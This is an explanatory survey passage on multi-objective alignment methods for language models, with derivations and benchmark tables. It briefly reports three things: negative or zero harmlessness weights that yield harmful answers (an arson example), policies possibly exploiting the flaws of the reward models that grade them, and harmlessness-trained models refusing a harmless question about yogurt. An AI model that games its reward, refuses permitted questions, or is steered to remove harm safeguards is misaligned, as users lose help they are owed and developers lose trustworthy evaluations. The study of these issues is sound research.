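A *rewarded soup* is a model made by averaging. Rame and colleagues start with a language model that already follows instructions, make one copy for each reward, and train each copy on its own reward by reinforcement learning. If $\theta_i$ is the list of parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, the soup's parameters are

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i$$

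where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. With coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75, a parameter that is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.5. The soup is the same size as a single copy and writes answers just as fast. To serve a particular user, a developer can try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the one that scores best by that user's standard.

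The alternative to mixing is to train a new policy for every weighting of the rewards. Lee and colleagues did this for eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 102 hours on a graphics processor. Training the two copies needed for a soup took 18.5 hours.

Averaging might not be expected to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The method rests on two working hypotheses. According to the first, every reward $k$ satisfies

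$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average score on reward $k$ of the model with parameters $\theta$. The right-hand side is the average score of a policy that picks one of the copies at random for each prompt. A soup should therefore do at least as well on every reward as a coin toss between the copies.

The second hypothesis is that the soups cover the whole Pareto front. Rame and colleagues limit this claim to policies that the same training procedure could reach, since better data or a better algorithm might produce better policies. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting that is realistic only if the copies stay close to each other. Starting from the same pretrained model helps keep them close, while the first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

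The original language-model tests, from 2023, used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to write summaries. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and another for factual accuracy. On both datasets, the soups scored above the straight line between the two copies, as the first hypothesis predicts. To test the second hypothesis, Rame and colleagues also trained policies on weighted mixtures of the two rewards. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better.

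| Texts to summarize | Rewarded soups | Training on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Training on mixed rewards did about 7 percent better than soups on news, while soups did less than 1 percent better on Reddit posts. Mixing models from two training runs therefore worked nearly as well as a whole series of runs, but the news result suggests that the second hypothesis is only approximately true. The scores came from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the summaries.

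### Logit mixing and the geometric mean

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep the trained models separate. For each token, every model reads the prompt and the answer so far and gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The method adds up these logits using the chosen weights. This amounts to raising each model's probability for a token to the power of that model's weight and multiplying the results:

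$$\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

After rescaling, this is the *weighted geometric mean* of the models' probabilities. If a token has probability 0.4 under one model and 0.1 under another, equal weights give it 0.2 before rescaling, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.25. A token that is almost impossible under one model therefore stays improbable in the mixture unless that model has a very small weight.

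There is a good reason to use the geometric mean. If it is applied to whole answers, it gives exactly the policy that is best for the weighted sum of the rewards. The proof starts from the best policy for a single reward $r_i$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi_i(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_i(x)}$$

The number $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every answer to the prompt. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

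$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\sum_i w_i}\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The weights add up to one, so the reference model appears once, as in the formula for a single reward. The denominator doesn't depend on the answer, so rescaling removes it. The result is the best policy for the reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$.

Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives each of them the same probability, $\beta$ is 1 and the weights are equal.

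| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Best policy for reward 1 | Best policy for reward 2 | Geometric mean | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 4 | 0 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | ln 4 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| C | ln 2 | ln 2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/3 |

Combining the rewards first gives the same result. Half of ln 4 is ln 2, so the average reward is ln 2 for all three answers, and the best policy gives each a probability of one third. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, both routes give probabilities of 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss would give 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14. With equal weights, this has the same average reward as one third each, but it incurs a KL penalty because it differs from the reference model.

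Exact mixing therefore lets developers choose the weights after training without changing the resulting policy. Like any fixed weighted sum of rewards, it can't reproduce every policy favored by a rule such as scoring each answer by its lowest reward. If the models were trained with different KL penalties $\beta_i$, reward $i$ has an effective weight of $w_i/\beta_i$, so halving a model's penalty doubles the effective weight of its reward.

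The KL penalty is essential here because without it, the best policy for reward 1 would always give answer A and the best policy for reward 2 would always give answer B. Nobody could tell from these two policies whether C was a good compromise or a terrible answer. Shi and colleagues use a similar example to show that no method of combining the models could recover this information. With the penalty, the probability each policy assigns to C reflects C's reward under the reward function that policy was trained on.

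### Sources of approximation error

Exact mixing requires rescaling over every possible answer, which is impractical for language, so logit mixing works one token at a time. This can change the result. Suppose two models each begin half their answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and always end the answer after "No". After "Yes", one model continues with "but" 90 percent of the time and "and" 10 percent of the time, while the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.15 for each of the two answers that begin with "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". After rescaling, 37.5 percent of answers should begin with "Yes". Token-by-token mixing instead gives 50 percent, because both models give the first token the same probabilities and the mixing at that step doesn't take into account how they differ on the second.

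Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance. Their method also searches for a high-scoring answer instead of drawing one at random, so it doesn't reproduce the probabilities in the table.

Imperfect training is another source of error. Suppose each model's log-probability for every answer is within $L$ of its ideal value, and the reference model's KL divergence from each trained or ideal model is at most $C$. Shi and colleagues prove that the mixture's shortfall in penalized reward, divided by $\beta$, is then at most

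$$2\,e^{C} L$$

When $L$ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.54 for $C = 1$ and about 4.0 for $C = 3$. The guarantee is therefore weak for models that have moved far from the reference model.

Averaging parameters introduces a further error because it only approximates averaging the logits. The approximation is close when training changes the parameters only slightly, since the logits then change almost in proportion, and it is exact when the models differ only in their final linear layer. But Shi and colleagues construct a small network for which averaging the parameters fails.

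The network chooses between three answers, and each of three rewards gives one point to a different answer. The reference model is again uniform and $\beta$ is 1. The network multiplies the parameters of two layers. The model trained on reward $i$ has a 1 in the position for answer $i$ in both layers and zeros elsewhere, so its logit for that answer is 1. Averaging the models with weights $\lambda_i$ shrinks the 1 in each layer to $\lambda_i$, so the logit becomes $\lambda_i^2$. With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but a soup with the same weights has logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9. The soup gives the third answer a probability of 42 percent instead of 45 percent.

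No other coefficients solve the problem. Adding the same constant $t$ to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the coefficients would have to be $\sqrt{t}$, $\sqrt{t+1/3}$ and $\sqrt{t+2/3}$. These add up to at least 1.39, but a soup's coefficients must add up to 1.

The error in this example is small, but averaging can also break a network. Suppose a network multiplies two parameters together. The values 2 and 3 give 6, and so do −2 and −3, but averaging the two pairs makes both parameters 0, so their product is 0. Shi and colleagues point out that signs can be reversed in the same way in the attention layers of a language model. Models that start from the same parameters are unlikely to end up with opposite signs, which is one reason soups need a shared start.

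### Comparisons between soups and logit mixing

In tests on Llama 2 7B, logit mixing usually achieved a better Pareto front than rewarded soups. When Shi and colleagues weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor equally, logit mixing's overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than that of rewarded soups. Training directly on mixed rewards did better than logit mixing for harmlessness and humor, but generally worse for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. In theory, both methods target the same policies, so the differences presumably come from imperfect training and how the mixture selects tokens.

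Soups require models with the same architecture and starting point, whereas logit mixing only requires models that divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 percent on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.7 percent for the coding model alone. But with nearly equal weights it scored 22.0 percent, lower than any of the three models alone. The derivation doesn't cover this case, because the models don't share a reference model.

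The weights can be negative, as long as they add up to one. When Shi and colleagues raised the weight on a helpfulness model from 1 to 5 and lowered the weight on a harmlessness model from 0 to −4, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Asked about arson, the mixture gave an enthusiastic answer, while a soup with the same coefficients kept repeating one word. Anyone who can set a negative weight can therefore use a harmlessness model to make answers more harmful.

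*Bone Soups*, a method from 2025, tries to make parameter averaging more accurate. As Lee and colleagues describe it, developers train each model on a skewed mixture of the rewards, such as 0.7 and 0.3 for one model and the reverse for the other, and adjust the averaging coefficients to account for the skew. If averaging worked perfectly, a user who wanted weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would need coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The skewed models would then produce the same policies as models trained on one reward each, so any improvement must come from smaller averaging errors, perhaps because models trained on similar rewards stay closer together.

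Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of soup on Llama 2 7B by measuring the area that each Pareto front dominates. A larger area is better.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.79 | 9.48 |
| Humor and helpfulness | 5.54 | 6.98 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.92 | 1.47 |

These are averages over five random seeds. Bone Soups did better on all three pairs, though its performance depends on the degree of skew. Lee and colleagues left out its extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Their own method, a single model that takes weights as input, did clearly better than both soups on the first two pairs and about as well as Bone Soups on the third. They didn't test logit mixing.

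### PRISM and its shared negative policy

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, add a term to logit mixing. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that favors answers which fail on any of the rewards. For each token, it subtracts the negative policy's logits $z^-$ from a weighted sum of the positive policies' logits $z_k^+$:

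$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

One test used positive weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25 and a $\gamma$ of 0.05.

Suppose the negative policy is the best policy for a failure score $\psi$, which is high whenever any reward is low. By the same derivation as before, the combined policy is the best one for the reward

$$\sum_k \alpha_k r_k - \gamma\, \psi(r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

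PRISM's training converts each reward's advantage to a number between 0 and 1, and the failure signal depends on a geometric mean of these numbers. An answer with 0.9 and 0.1 has a geometric mean of 0.3, while an answer with 0.5 and 0.5 has a geometric mean of 0.5. The uneven answer therefore counts as the worse failure, although both have the same ordinary average.

PRISM can thus favor a different trade-off than a fixed weighted sum. The difference comes from the added term, and a developer could in principle train one policy on this combined reward instead of training separate policies. Liang and colleagues argue for separate policies on the practical ground that they interfere less with each other during training.

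PRISM only approximates this ideal. All its policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix, so training one positive policy also changes the others. After each round, the combined policy becomes the reference model for the next round and generates the answers used for training. The positive policies therefore depend on the weights used during training. If a user later chooses different weights, the result may not match what training with those weights would have produced.

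Liang and colleagues trained small models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly and in a set format. PRISM's overall score exceeded the strongest competing method's by 17.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 8.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The 8.0-point gain appears to be inflated by an arithmetic error. The paper gives PRISM an average of 58.45 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but the three results behind it (87.95, 29.24 and 25.67) average 47.62. Correcting this reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

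Most of the 17.8-point gain comes from formatting. On GPQA, 81 percent of the DeepSeek model's answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 26 percent with the strongest competitor, GDPO. Accuracy was 33.0 percent with PRISM and 28.4 percent with GDPO, while guessing among four options would score 25 percent.

Tests on tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B help separate the effect of the negative policy from that of having several positive policies. The table gives two accuracy figures because the researchers scored the answers both by the rules used in training and by the benchmark's own rules.

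| Method | Correct format | Accuracy, training rules | Accuracy, benchmark rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 95.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| PRISM without the negative policy | 94.9% | 34.8% | 52.8% |
| PRISM with one shared positive policy | 94.0% | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| GDPO | 93.8% | 36.4% | 52.1% |

Removing the negative policy lowers PRISM's scores on all three measures, and so does replacing the separate positive policies with one. Without the negative policy, PRISM scores higher than GDPO on two measures and lower on the third. These results are weak evidence that the negative policy and the separate positive policies both help, since differences of about a point could arise by chance between training runs.

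### MATO and weights that change during an answer

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It gives one model several versions of the prompt, each with a different preference, such as a request for concise language, and mixes the resulting logits. It estimates how well a token satisfies a preference by comparing the token's probability with and without that preference in the prompt. The derivation for the geometric mean motivates this comparison by showing that $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an ideal single-reward policy and the reference model equals the reward minus a constant. *MATO* substitutes a prompted model for the ideal policy, and how well this works is an empirical question.

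MATO adds up these estimates over the answer so far, giving each preference a running total $\hat{R}_k$. Before each new token, it recalculates the weights:

$$w_k = \frac{w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-\hat{R}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{init}}\, e^{-\hat{R}_j/\tau}}$$

Here $w_k^{\text{init}}$ is the weight the user chose, and $\tau$ controls how far the weights can move. If two preferences start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, a $\tau$ of 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, giving more influence to the preference with the lower total. ArmoRM's gate can't do this, because it sets the weights from the prompt alone.

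Luo and colleagues obtain the formula by looking for the weights that make the weighted total lowest, with a penalty for moving away from the user's choice. The resulting minimum is

$$-\tau \ln \sum_k w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-\hat{R}_k/\tau}$$

which equals 1.38 in the example. This lies between the lower total, 1, and the average, 1.5, so the rule behaves like a soft minimum. Like PRISM's failure score, it changes the trade-off by giving extra importance to whatever is going badly. A user who sets equal weights is therefore choosing a starting point, and the rate at which MATO trades one preference for another can change with every token.

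MATO also mixes in the model's predictions for a prompt that lists all the preferences, then runs 80 small updates per token to strengthen their effect. Luo and colleagues tested these parts on Qwen3-0.6B with four preferences per question. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every preference.

| Version | Answers scoring at least 3 on all four | Average score | Average of each answer's lowest score |
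|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing at the user's weights | 21% | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| With changing weights | 24% | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| With the extra updates | 26% | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| With both | 27% | 2.99 | 1.87 |

Changing the weights mainly raises the lowest scores, as intended. Mixing at the user's weights did no better than listing all the preferences in one prompt, which averaged 2.78, although that figure comes from the full test set and the ablation used only part of it. Most of MATO's improvement with Llama-3.1-8B came from stating the preferences. With no preferences in the prompt, 34 percent of answers scored at least 3 on all four preferences, compared with 66 percent with a single prompt listing them and 73 percent with MATO.

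Luo and colleagues also compared MATO with logit mixing of trained models on humor and helpfulness, using Qwen3-8B. The trained models responded smoothly to changes in the weights but generally scored lower than MATO. This is surprising, because they were trained on the same reward models that scored the answers, and it suggests that their policies were far from the ideal policies the derivation assumes. Training for logit mixing took 131 hours, while MATO needed no training. MATO took 0.16 seconds to generate each token, compared with 0.12 for logit mixing and 0.05 for a single trained model.

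## Models that take the weights as an input

Training a separate model for every setting of the weights is direct but takes a lot of compute. Mixing models after training makes the weights easy to change, but the mixtures themselves are not trained. A *weight-conditioned policy* is a single model that takes the weights as an input and is trained on many different weights.

### One model for each setting

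If weights change in steps of a tenth, two principles allow 11 settings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. Each setting needs its own training run. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which takes less compute per run because it builds on DPO and so needs no reinforcement learning.

DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. Any policy $\pi$ is the best one for the reward

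$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. A policy's probabilities therefore imply the difference in reward between two answers.

In MODPO, the implied reward is the weighted sum of all the principles. Suppose raters have compared answers for helpfulness, which has weight $w_1$, and a reward model $r_2$ scores harmlessness, which has weight $w_2$. If raters found $y_c$ more helpful than $y_r$, the loss for that pair is

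$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta - w_2\,\big(r_2(x,y_c) - r_2(x,y_r)\big)}{w_1}\right)$$

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

The term $\beta\Delta$ is $y_c$'s implied lead in the weighted sum. Subtracting the harmlessness part, called the margin, leaves the part that comes from helpfulness. Dividing by $w_1$ converts this into a lead in helpfulness points, and $\sigma$ turns the lead into the probability that a rater picks $y_c$. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' actual choices.

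Suppose both weights are 0.5, and $y_c$ leads by one point on helpfulness but trails by two on harmlessness. Its lead in the weighted sum is −0.5. When $\beta\Delta$ equals −0.5, the fraction is (−0.5 + 1)/0.5 = 1, which matches the one-point lead in helpfulness. The policy therefore learns to favor the less helpful answer, relative to the reference model, while ordinary DPO on the same comparisons would favor the more helpful one.

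In theory, MODPO gives the same policies as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. For safety training, it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For answering questions about a text, it took 9.4 hours, compared with 34.0. In a test where two existing reward models replaced human raters, Zhou and colleagues found MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. But each new set of weights still requires training another model.

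### Target scores in the prompt

According to Lee and colleagues, SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) both write target scores into the prompt. During training, the prompt includes the scores an example answer received, and the model learns to imitate that answer. Afterwards, a user can request other scores. Rewards-in-Context also converts a user's weights into target scores and adds rounds in which the model writes new answers and trains on those that score well.

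This training avoids reinforcement learning, but it requires scored examples, and the developer has to know the range of each score to request sensible values. A user could ask for top scores on two principles when no answer can achieve both. Imitation also limits how far a model can improve on its examples. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that Rewards-in-Context covered a wide range of trade-offs early in training and then stopped improving.

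### Weights in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, puts the weights in the prompt. At each training step, the program draws random weights, rounds them to one decimal place and inserts them before the user's request, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The policy generates two answers. Reward models, which don't receive the weights, score both answers, and the one with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred answer in a DPO update.

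Suppose the answers score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7), with helpfulness first. Under weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 0.76 and 0.54, so training favors the first answer. Under weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they are 0.34 and 0.66, so it favors the second. The model's input differs between the two cases only in the text before the request, so its choice of answer has to depend on that text.

MO-ODPO uses one model and needs no extra computation when generating answers. On two datasets, PaLM 2 models trained this way had better trade-offs than Rewards-in-Context and rewarded soups. But the result may depend on the base model. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method on Llama 2 7B with a small set of trainable parameters, changing the weights barely changed the scores. They suggest that the starting model must already be steerable, because two similar answers get the same label under almost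 any weights.

### Weights in the parameters

Panacea (2024) feeds the weights into the network's layers. It uses *low-rank adapters*, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen matrices of a base model. An adapter can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Panacea sets some of these numbers, one per principle, to the user's weights. Changing a weight strengthens or weakens the corresponding pattern in every adapted layer. Training draws weights at random and raises the average weighted sum of the rewards. Each principle adds only a few parameters to the model.

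Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps a set of parameters for each principle and averages them with the user's weights, as a rewarded soup does. Unlike a soup, it also trains the mixtures. Each training step draws weights, mixes the parameters with them, and updates the parameters to raise the weighted sum of the rewards. Developers can reduce storage by sharing some parameters between principles. Gupta and colleagues object that mixing parameters again for every request takes a lot of computation when each user has different weights.

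### Measuring a front

Researchers evaluate these models by running them at a series of weight settings, often eleven, and plotting the average scores. They usually summarize the results with *hypervolume*. For two principles, this is the area containing every point, down to a fixed reference point, that at least one setting equals or beats on both scores. If three settings score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) and the reference point is (0, 0), the area is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

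A model that ignored the weights and always scored (2.5, 2.5) would have a hypervolume of 6.25, which is higher. Hypervolume also stays the same if the weights are shuffled, even if asking for more honesty then produces less honesty. It depends on the reference point and the units of the scores, so researchers can't compare values from different papers.

Measures of control partly fill this gap. Kendall's tau compares the order of the weights with the order of the results. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order lowers tau to 0.96. Tau doesn't measure how far the scores move, so some researchers also report the *span*, the difference between the highest and lowest average score on a principle.

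A Pareto front can be short because of the rewards rather than the model. If one kind of answer is nearly the best on both scores, there is little to trade off. Lee and colleagues tested two reward models for summaries whose rankings were almost independent of each other. Their single model ended up at practically the same point whatever the weights, and models trained separately for each setting spread out only slightly.

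### Which weights to train on

A model can perform badly on weights that were rare in its training. Suppose 10 percent of the training weights emphasize humor above everything else. One policy scores a weighted total of 5 on ordinary weights and 1 on humor-heavy ones, while another scores 4 and 2. Their averages are 4.6 and 3.8, so training on the average favors the first policy, even though it does worse on humor-heavy weights.

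Developers usually draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. When its parameter $\alpha$ is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely; lower values give more extreme weights and higher values more balanced ones. Gupta and colleagues found that a low $\alpha$ produced an assistant that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ led the model to write much the same summaries for all weights. Lee and colleagues likewise found that balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness.

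Their own method, MAESTRO (October 2026), changes the distribution during training. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. An adversary picks the distribution's parameters to make the policy's average weighted total as low as possible, while the policy learns to raise it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta, \mathbf{w})\big]$$

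Here $\mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta, \mathbf{w})$ is the list of average scores the policy gets when its prompt states the weights $\mathbf{w}$. In each round, the policy answers eight prompts under weights from the current distribution. The adversary then shifts the distribution towards weights that led to low total scores, using each answer's approximate rank on each reward so that the reward with the largest scale doesn't dominate. The policy then answers 64 prompts under weights from the new distribution and learns from the results by ordinary reinforcement learning.

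The adversary can't distinguish neglected weights from difficult ones. In the example with the blunt and flattering answers, the best possible total is 10 when all the weight is on honesty but 5 when the weights are equal, so even a perfect policy would appear to perform worst on equal weights.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two sets of assistant prompts, BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives the BeaverTails results, averaged over five runs. "Worst setting" is the lowest weighted total among the eleven settings tested.

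| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume | Worst setting | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

On summaries, MAESTRO did worse in its worst setting than three of the four other methods did in theirs. To isolate the adversary's effect, Lee and colleagues also trained the model with three fixed distributions. The adversary helped modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF and much more for humor and helpfulness.

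When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and other game if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights it adds advice about licenses, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. The model's ability to follow weights also carried over to objectives it wasn't trained to balance. When Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives and named another pair in the prompt, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's scores did with the same instructions.

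Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context and 20.37 for Panacea. Much of the difference is because those two methods used additional stages or passes through the data. One of the eleven separate training runs took about 9.3 hours, so MAESTRO covers all the weights in roughly the time it takes to train for one.

### MOC and weights as target scores

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which also puts the weights in the prompt. MOC trains the model to raise the weighted sum but adds a penalty when the model's average scores differ too much from the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty pulls the average scores towards 0.8 and 0.2. A method similar to MGDA sets the balance between the weighted sum and the penalty at each step, using a shortcut that avoids computing separate gradients.

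The penalty helps where a weighted sum gives little control. In a small game, a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on weighted sums tended to favor one activity almost regardless of the weights, as happens when the Pareto front is straight and nearly all weights select one end of it. With the penalty, a single agent reached points between the two ends that matched the weights.

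But the penalty also treats weights as scores, which makes sense only if the rewards are suitably scaled. Average scores of 0.9 and 0.6 beat 0.8 and 0.2 on both principles, yet they incur a larger penalty. Training could even stop at a policy that might still improve on both, because the penalty cancels the pull of the weighted sum. He and colleagues accept that higher rewards are not always better for a user who wants a particular balance.

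He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one A6000 graphics card. For humor and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.18, compared with 6.77 for separate models. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.22, compared with 9.05. Tau was 1 for both pairs, for the single model and the separate models alike. The hypervolumes are surprising, since a well-trained separate model should do at least as well as the single model on the weighted sum for its own weights. The team trained separate models for only five settings, which may explain part of the gap, and those models may also have been poorly trained. The single model still responded in the right order to weights it had not seen in training.

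### Jointly trained adapters

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes LambdaMix, which combines the idea behind Conditional Language Policy with the normalized rewards of GDPO. LambdaMix adds one adapter per objective to a frozen model. The same weights set how much each adapter contributes and how much each normalized reward counts. Because the model writes its answers with the adapters mixed in, the adapters learn together, and each learns from all the rewards.

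In experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, the user's weights had a large effect only if both the adapter mixture and the reward weights varied during training. The researchers trained versions with the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at equal weights, then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

| Adapter mixture in training | Reward weights in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
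|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied to match | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Varied | Fixed | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Fixed | Varied | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Training pushes every mixture towards the same balance if the reward weights are fixed. If the mixture is fixed instead, the model gets no information about which reward weights apply. The last row also shows the weakness of hypervolume, since that version almost ignores the user's weights but scores only 0.054 below the full method.

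A version with the weights in the prompt had spans of only 0.30 and 0.38. Karouzos and Aletras attribute this to the difficulty of learning what written priorities mean. MAESTRO's results suggest that putting the weights in the prompt can work well if training covers the right weights, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

LambdaMix also gave wide control on mathematics problems with formatting instructions. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on accuracy from 0 to 1 increased the share of correct answers from 47 to 95 percent and reduced compliance with the instructions from 98 to 75 percent. Both scores moved in the expected direction at every step. Training used 32,000 answers, compared with 160,000 for five separate models. The tests covered only two objectives at a time. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix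 on both tasks.

Average scores can change steadily with the weights even when scores on a single prompt do not. On a prompt about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

### Grading with the training rewards

In many of these tests, the reward models that trained a policy also grade it, so a policy can get a good Pareto front by exploiting their flaws. This problem affects MODPO's tests on answering questions about a text and the main comparisons for MAESTRO and MOC. In the MAESTRO tests, for example, "humor" is the output of a classifier that rewards brief, casual replies.

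Lee and colleagues checked their results by scoring the same answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still ranked first on harmlessness and helpfulness, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The check also revealed a flaw in the harmlessness rewards for HH-RLHF. With a high weight on harmlessness, models refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model had rewarded such refusals, while the new one penalized them.

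When Gupta and colleagues used a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as a judge, it also preferred MO-ODPO to the other methods. The mathematics results for LambdaMix are stronger evidence of control, because a program can check a numerical answer. Zhou and colleagues and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use human evaluators.

### What weighted sums leave out

MODPO, MO-ODPO, Panacea, Conditional Language Policy and MAESTRO all optimize weighted sums. For any given weights, each is meant to produce the same policy as separate training on that weighted sum. These methods let a user choose the weights after training, but they don't offer kinds of trade-off that separate training couldn't. LambdaMix optimizes a weighted sum of normalized rewards, and MOC optimizes a weighted sum with an added penalty.

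As with any weighted sum, no setting of the weights can express a veto. If each answer counts on its own, no setting can select an unsupported point either, such as the middling answer that scores 4 for honesty and 4 for warmth. In principle, a SteerLM user could get that answer by requesting those scores directly, if the training data contained such answers.

MO-ODPO first rescales each reward to run from about 0 to 1, while MAESTRO trains its policy on the raw scores, so "50% harmless" can mean different things in the two systems. Evenly spaced weights also tend to produce unevenly spaced results, so even if people can say what weights they want, it is hard to predict what changing a weight from 50 to 60 percent will do.

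A model that accepts any weights also accepts a weight of zero on harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test whether the available settings produce harmful answers before release and restrict them where necessary. A developer who does this still decides which trade-offs users can choose.

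## Letting users choose the weights

A model that takes weights as an input lets someone other than the developer decide how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Researchers discuss this as part of *pluralistic alignment*, the aim that AI systems should serve people whose values differ. The user's actual control depends on how changing a weight changes the answers. Whether users should have that control depends partly on who else the answers affect.

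### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a specified attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

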